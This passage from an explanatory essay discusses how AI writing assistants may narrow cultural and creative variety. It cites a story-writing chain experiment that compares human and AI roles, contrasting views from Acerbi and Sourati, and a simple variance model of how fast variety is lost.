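Local models could give communities different attractors, but only if their training differs enough. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models come from different countries and still wrote the same advertising phrase. A community that has little written material, or that trains its model on a larger model's output, might end up with much the same assistant as other communities.

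### Dividing the work

People can also change which parts of a task they give to an assistant. Chenyi Li and colleagues tested this with their chains of story writers. Each chain began with a plan and a draft, followed by two rounds in which one participant gave feedback and another revised the story. The AI participants used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by now. Variety here means the average difference between final stories from separate chains that started from the same prompt:

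| Who did the work | Variety across stories |
|---|---|
| AI at every stage | 0.19 |
| People gave the feedback, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| A person wrote the plan, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| People made the revisions, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| People at every stage | 0.53 |

Human feedback made almost no difference because the AI revisers mostly ignored it. A human draft added variety at first, but later AI revisions removed more of that variety than they did when a person wrote the plan instead. The events in a person's plan tended to survive because AI revisers mostly kept what they received. Human revisers changed more, and no AI edited the text after the last human revision.

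Readers rated all-AI stories 5.1 out of 7 for creativity and all-human stories 4.4. They rated stories planned by people about as creative as all-AI stories. Stories revised by people averaged 4.5, but the difference from all-AI stories was not statistically significant. The comparison of variety slightly favours revision, because each revision chain included two human revisers but only one person wrote each plan.

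Nguyen and colleagues also found more variety when people produced the final text. When a single model supplied the ideas and people wrote them up, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Both experiments fit the reconstruction account well, since an assistant's pull reduces variety less when a person has already settled the content or makes the last changes. But both concern creative work, and nobody has tested whether people's opinions stay more varied when they decide what they think before asking an assistant.

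### Whether new variety will keep up

刘's article on a September 2026 *Nature* feature includes a hopeful view from Acerbi, who points out that some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have fallen during globalisation, while new cultures have kept appearing on a small scale. According to the article, people want to be distinctive, which makes culture resilient.

Sourati is more worried. He argues that earlier technologies mainly carried information, whereas generative AI also shapes it. In their review, he and his colleagues warn that losing varied ways of thinking could make people collectively less adaptable. A society that has abandoned an unusual idea can't turn to it when circumstances change, and a new slang or online subculture is a poor substitute for a lost language or way of reasoning.

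They could both be right, because variety depends on how fast it disappears as well as how fast it arises. In the pull model with chance included, the variance settles at

E / (1 − (1 − a)²)

where E is the variance that new differences add in each round and a is the attractor's strength. If a is 0.1, the population keeps about 5.3 times E. If assistants raise it to 0.3, the population keeps only about 2.0 times E. New variety arises just as fast as before, as Acerbi expects, but the population retains less than two-fifths as much. To make up the difference, people would have to produce about 2.7 times as much new variety in every round.
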